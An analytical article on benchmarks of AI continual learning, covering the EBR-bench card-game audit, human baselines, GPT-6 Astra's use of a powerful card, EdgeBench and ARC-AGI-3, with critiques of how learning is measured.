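Generality Labs, an independent organisation that Epoch AI hired to audit EBR-bench, reviewed the benchmark's first version on July 31. It found no particular flaws in the game as a task, apart from a bug in the game program that the developers fixed in August. It was less convinced by the benchmark as a test of continual learning. The auditors thought the set-up "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that it did not give models the conditions they needed to show their abilities. They issued no overall verdict because their review format was not yet standardised.

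They mainly argued that an agent could learn only through its notes and the summaries made at compaction. They suggested running the agents with notes or compaction switched off to see how much each contributed. Epoch responded with the shortened run, which has far fewer notes and compactions. It argued that switching either off completely would make the game impractical to play.

The shortened run measures the benefit of extra practice, but it cannot show whether the agent retained lessons through its notes or its summaries. Replacing the agent's notes with notes on a different game, as suggested earlier for handbooks, would test the notes using less compute.

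The auditors also found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. They recommended regular sessions for reorganising notes, a warning before each compaction, and compaction between playthroughs instead of during them. Epoch AI declined all three because it wants to measure whether a model can organise its notes and cope with compaction without help.

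That is reasonable to measure, but it means a low score may reflect a badly timed summary rather than a failure to draw the right lesson.

Another suggestion was to use one compaction method for all models. Epoch's researchers found it compelling but kept each company's own method, since that is what people would use in practice. Differences in results between two companies' models may therefore partly reflect their compaction methods.

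Finally, the auditors asked for many more playthroughs. The institute tried runs of 18 but dropped them in September because the extra practice cost a lot and had little effect. It accepts that EBR-bench probably does not measure the most that models can learn.

### Fifteen human players

The expert's 20 objectives showed what was possible, but not how quickly people learn. Between July 15 and August 15, Epoch had 15 people play under conditions as close as possible to the agents'. They came from the developers' personal and professional networks, and their experience with games, including this one, varied. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for scoring at least 10 and 50% for at least 15.

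The participants used a text interface built on the same game program. Like the agents, they had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. They could stop early if they declared in advance that their next two playthroughs would be the scored ones, which prevented anyone from stopping after a lucky game and counting it. Two people dropped out early, and the published results exclude them. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

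Epoch AI calculated learning scores differently for people and agents. People cannot have a fresh-start control, so the researchers took the better score from each person's two counted playthroughs and subtracted the better score from their first two. But people knew that their early games would not count and could have spent them exploring, while an agent in a shortened run was trying to score from the start. This difference would make people appear to learn more.

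The researchers found from the records of play that nobody treated the early games as throwaways. That makes a large distortion unlikely, though players who are trying to do well can still take a detour to see what happens. Recruiting some experienced players has the opposite effect, since they had less left to learn.

A fairer comparison would calculate both the same way, by subtracting an agent's results in its first two playthroughs from those in its last two within the same full run.

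### GPT-6 Astra and the powerful card

GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than any earlier model. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's developers. It did this by exploiting one card that lets the player bypass much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had worked out how much it could do.

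Epoch's researchers then banned the card and removed it from all the reference materials, because they wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". They retested several other leading models and found that the ban had no significant effect on their scores. The leaderboard now shows the new results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, and the results from before the ban for the other older models.

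There is a good case for counting Astra's discovery as learning. The strategy was legal, and the best human participant used the same card. Finding the options that are much stronger than the rest is a large part of getting good at a new game, particularly one in which players choose their own decks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the institute's newsletter, wrote that Astra had "discovered a creative way to break" the benchmark. In July, one of the agents' weaknesses was that they explored too few options, though poor tactics held them back more.

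Astra's perfect scores may not show that it learned from experience. Agents can read the cards, so Astra might have recognised the card's power from its text before playing, in which case the scores would reflect good reasoning from the rules. Even if Astra needed practice to discover the card's power, a player that relies on one card may have learned little about the rest of the game.

Comparing full and shortened runs with the card allowed would largely settle this. If Astra also had perfect scores when it played only twice, it did not need eight playthroughs of practice. If the perfect scores appeared only in full runs, the discovery depended on experience and should count as learning, however narrow it was. The ban tests a separate question, how broad the lesson is, by showing how well Astra plays without the card.

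If the card is allowed, the benchmark can't measure further improvement once a model scores 21 every time. But banning it removes what may have been the most valuable thing to discover, so the benchmark could understate how much a good explorer learns. Since September, the plan has been to run new models both with and without the card and to use the score without it as the official one.

Version 4 gives models another way to explore through an optional team set-up, in which a lead agent can assign practice games to up to four others, which play at the same time. None of them can start a scored game until all the practice is finished. Any gain in this set-up must be credited to the team and its scaffold, so it does not show that a single agent has become better at learning.

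### Learning gains since October

At the time of the audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Epoch AI had measured a gain of five objectives (24% of the maximum score) for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, which it does not identify, and gains of two to three objectives for other leading models.

Luck could still explain much of the smaller gains. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of three objectives, and each condition has five runs, the standard error of the learning score is 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 objectives. A gain would then have to be about 4.4 objectives to be significant, so a gain of five would qualify but a gain of two or three would not. Gains across several models are more convincing than a gain in any one. However, Opus 5.5's figure seems to be the highest of several noisy results, and the highest is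 usually an overestimate.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three more recent models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This overturns the July conclusion that practice made no visible difference. Opus 5.5 had improved earlier, but the newer models could still be the first to improve substantially if its gain appeared in only one setting.

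The comparison with people in Ou's title needs more caution because the researchers calculated learning scores so differently for people and models. The human group may also have been small and mixed, since 13 people remained after the dropouts. But if people's early games make their gains look too large, the models may be even closer to people than the title implies.

Better notes are a likely reason for the change. Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. That is only a correlation, and more capable models may also be better at following their notes. Giving one model another's notes would separate the ability to take good notes from the ability to follow them.

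### EdgeBench

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the group behind ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, appeared one day after the discouraging first results on Earthborne Rangers and reports much more encouraging ones. Agents' performance improved steadily with time, following a regular mathematical relationship called a scaling law. Each task runs for at least 12 hours, and selected runs continue beyond 72.

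EdgeBench has 134 tasks in six families. According to the designers' records, human experts would need an average of 57 hours per task. Only eight tasks are games or simulators, including text adventures and the dungeon-exploration game NetHack. Every task provides feedback meant to help the agent improve during the run.

Much of this improvement may come from accumulated work rather than learning across games. An agent that works on one project for 12 hours keeps the project as well as its experience. If it is writing a program and fixes one bug every hour, its score will rise steadily all day, even if it is no better at fixing bugs in the last hour than in the first. In Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, every playthrough starts from the beginning, and only notes and summaries carry over.

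The way researchers score a long run can also produce a smooth curve. If they record the best result so far, the curve can never fall. Suppose an agent makes random attempts that average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. Its best result will average about 65 after ten attempts and 75 after a hundred, even if it learns nothing. Averaging over 134 tasks smooths the curve further, because a sudden jump in one task barely changes the average.

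A regular curve is good evidence that extra time helps, which matters to anyone who wants an agent to finish a long project. To show that the agent learned, researchers would need to give a copy of it the half-finished project without the history or notes and see whether the copy progressed more slowly.

### Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested roughly 500 members of the public and compares Astra's number of actions on each level with the median among those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average.

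ARC Prize uses the number of actions a player takes as a measure of how much experience the player needed, but that number also depends on how well the player plans once the rules are clear. Suppose a person takes 20 actions to work out a level's rules and 40 more to complete it. A model that also took 20 actions to learn the rules but then completed the level in nine would use 52% fewer actions overall, even though it learned the rules no faster. Counting only the actions before a player first predicts the results of its moves correctly would measure learning better.

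Even so, nobody told Astra the rules, so it must have learned something from each game to finish it. This learning mostly happens within an episode. An agent can carry what it learns in one level to the next, but the results do not show whether playing one game made Astra better at another.

Astra's results depended heavily on what the scaffold let it keep. In the standard set-up, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories.

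| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize praises the precision of Astra's notes, which used a compact, code-like shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should come next. Yet with these notes alone, the model scored at least 35 percentage points lower than in the second set-up at every level of effort. The second set-up was also cheaper, perhaps because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

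This strengthens the auditors' complaint about EBR-bench. A model that depends on notes can look like a poor learner when the same model with a fuller memory would not. Unlike the other test, though, Earthborne Rangers produces so much text that no current model could keep ten playthroughs in its context, and any model will lose some information in a long enough run.

### Why the results differ

Better models are the simplest explanation for the change on EBR-bench between July and the end of the year. They cannot easily explain the contrast with EdgeBench, because the two sets of results came out a day apart. A difference in the kind of feedback is a more likely explanation for that contrast.

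In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single observation can establish a rule. In Earthborne Rangers, an agent that completes only six of the 21 objectives may have chosen a bad deck, taken too much fatigue or drawn its cards in an unlucky order. It also may not know what the other 15 objectives are. Eight practice playthroughs give it few chances to work out which of these causes lowered its score. An EdgeBench agent gets feedback designed for improving its work and can act on it without starting over.

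The number of hours played explains less on its own. Eight practice playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take a person 16 to 32 hours, longer than the shortest EdgeBench run, and increasing the number of playthroughs from 10 to 18 hardly helped the models tested. But the institute ended those longer runs before it reported any of the larger gains. Models that can learn from eight practice games might learn more from 28, so the earlier null result may not apply to them.

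Researchers could test these explanations by changing one feature of EBR-bench at a time. They could give the agent a list of the 21 objectives, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in not knowing what to aim for. They could report fatigue after every round alongside the expert's figure, so that the agent would know long before the end of a game that its tactics were poor. They could keep the cards in the same order in every playthrough to remove the luck. They would then need a final test with newly shuffled cards, because otherwise an agent could improve by memorising a route, as agents did in the text adventures.
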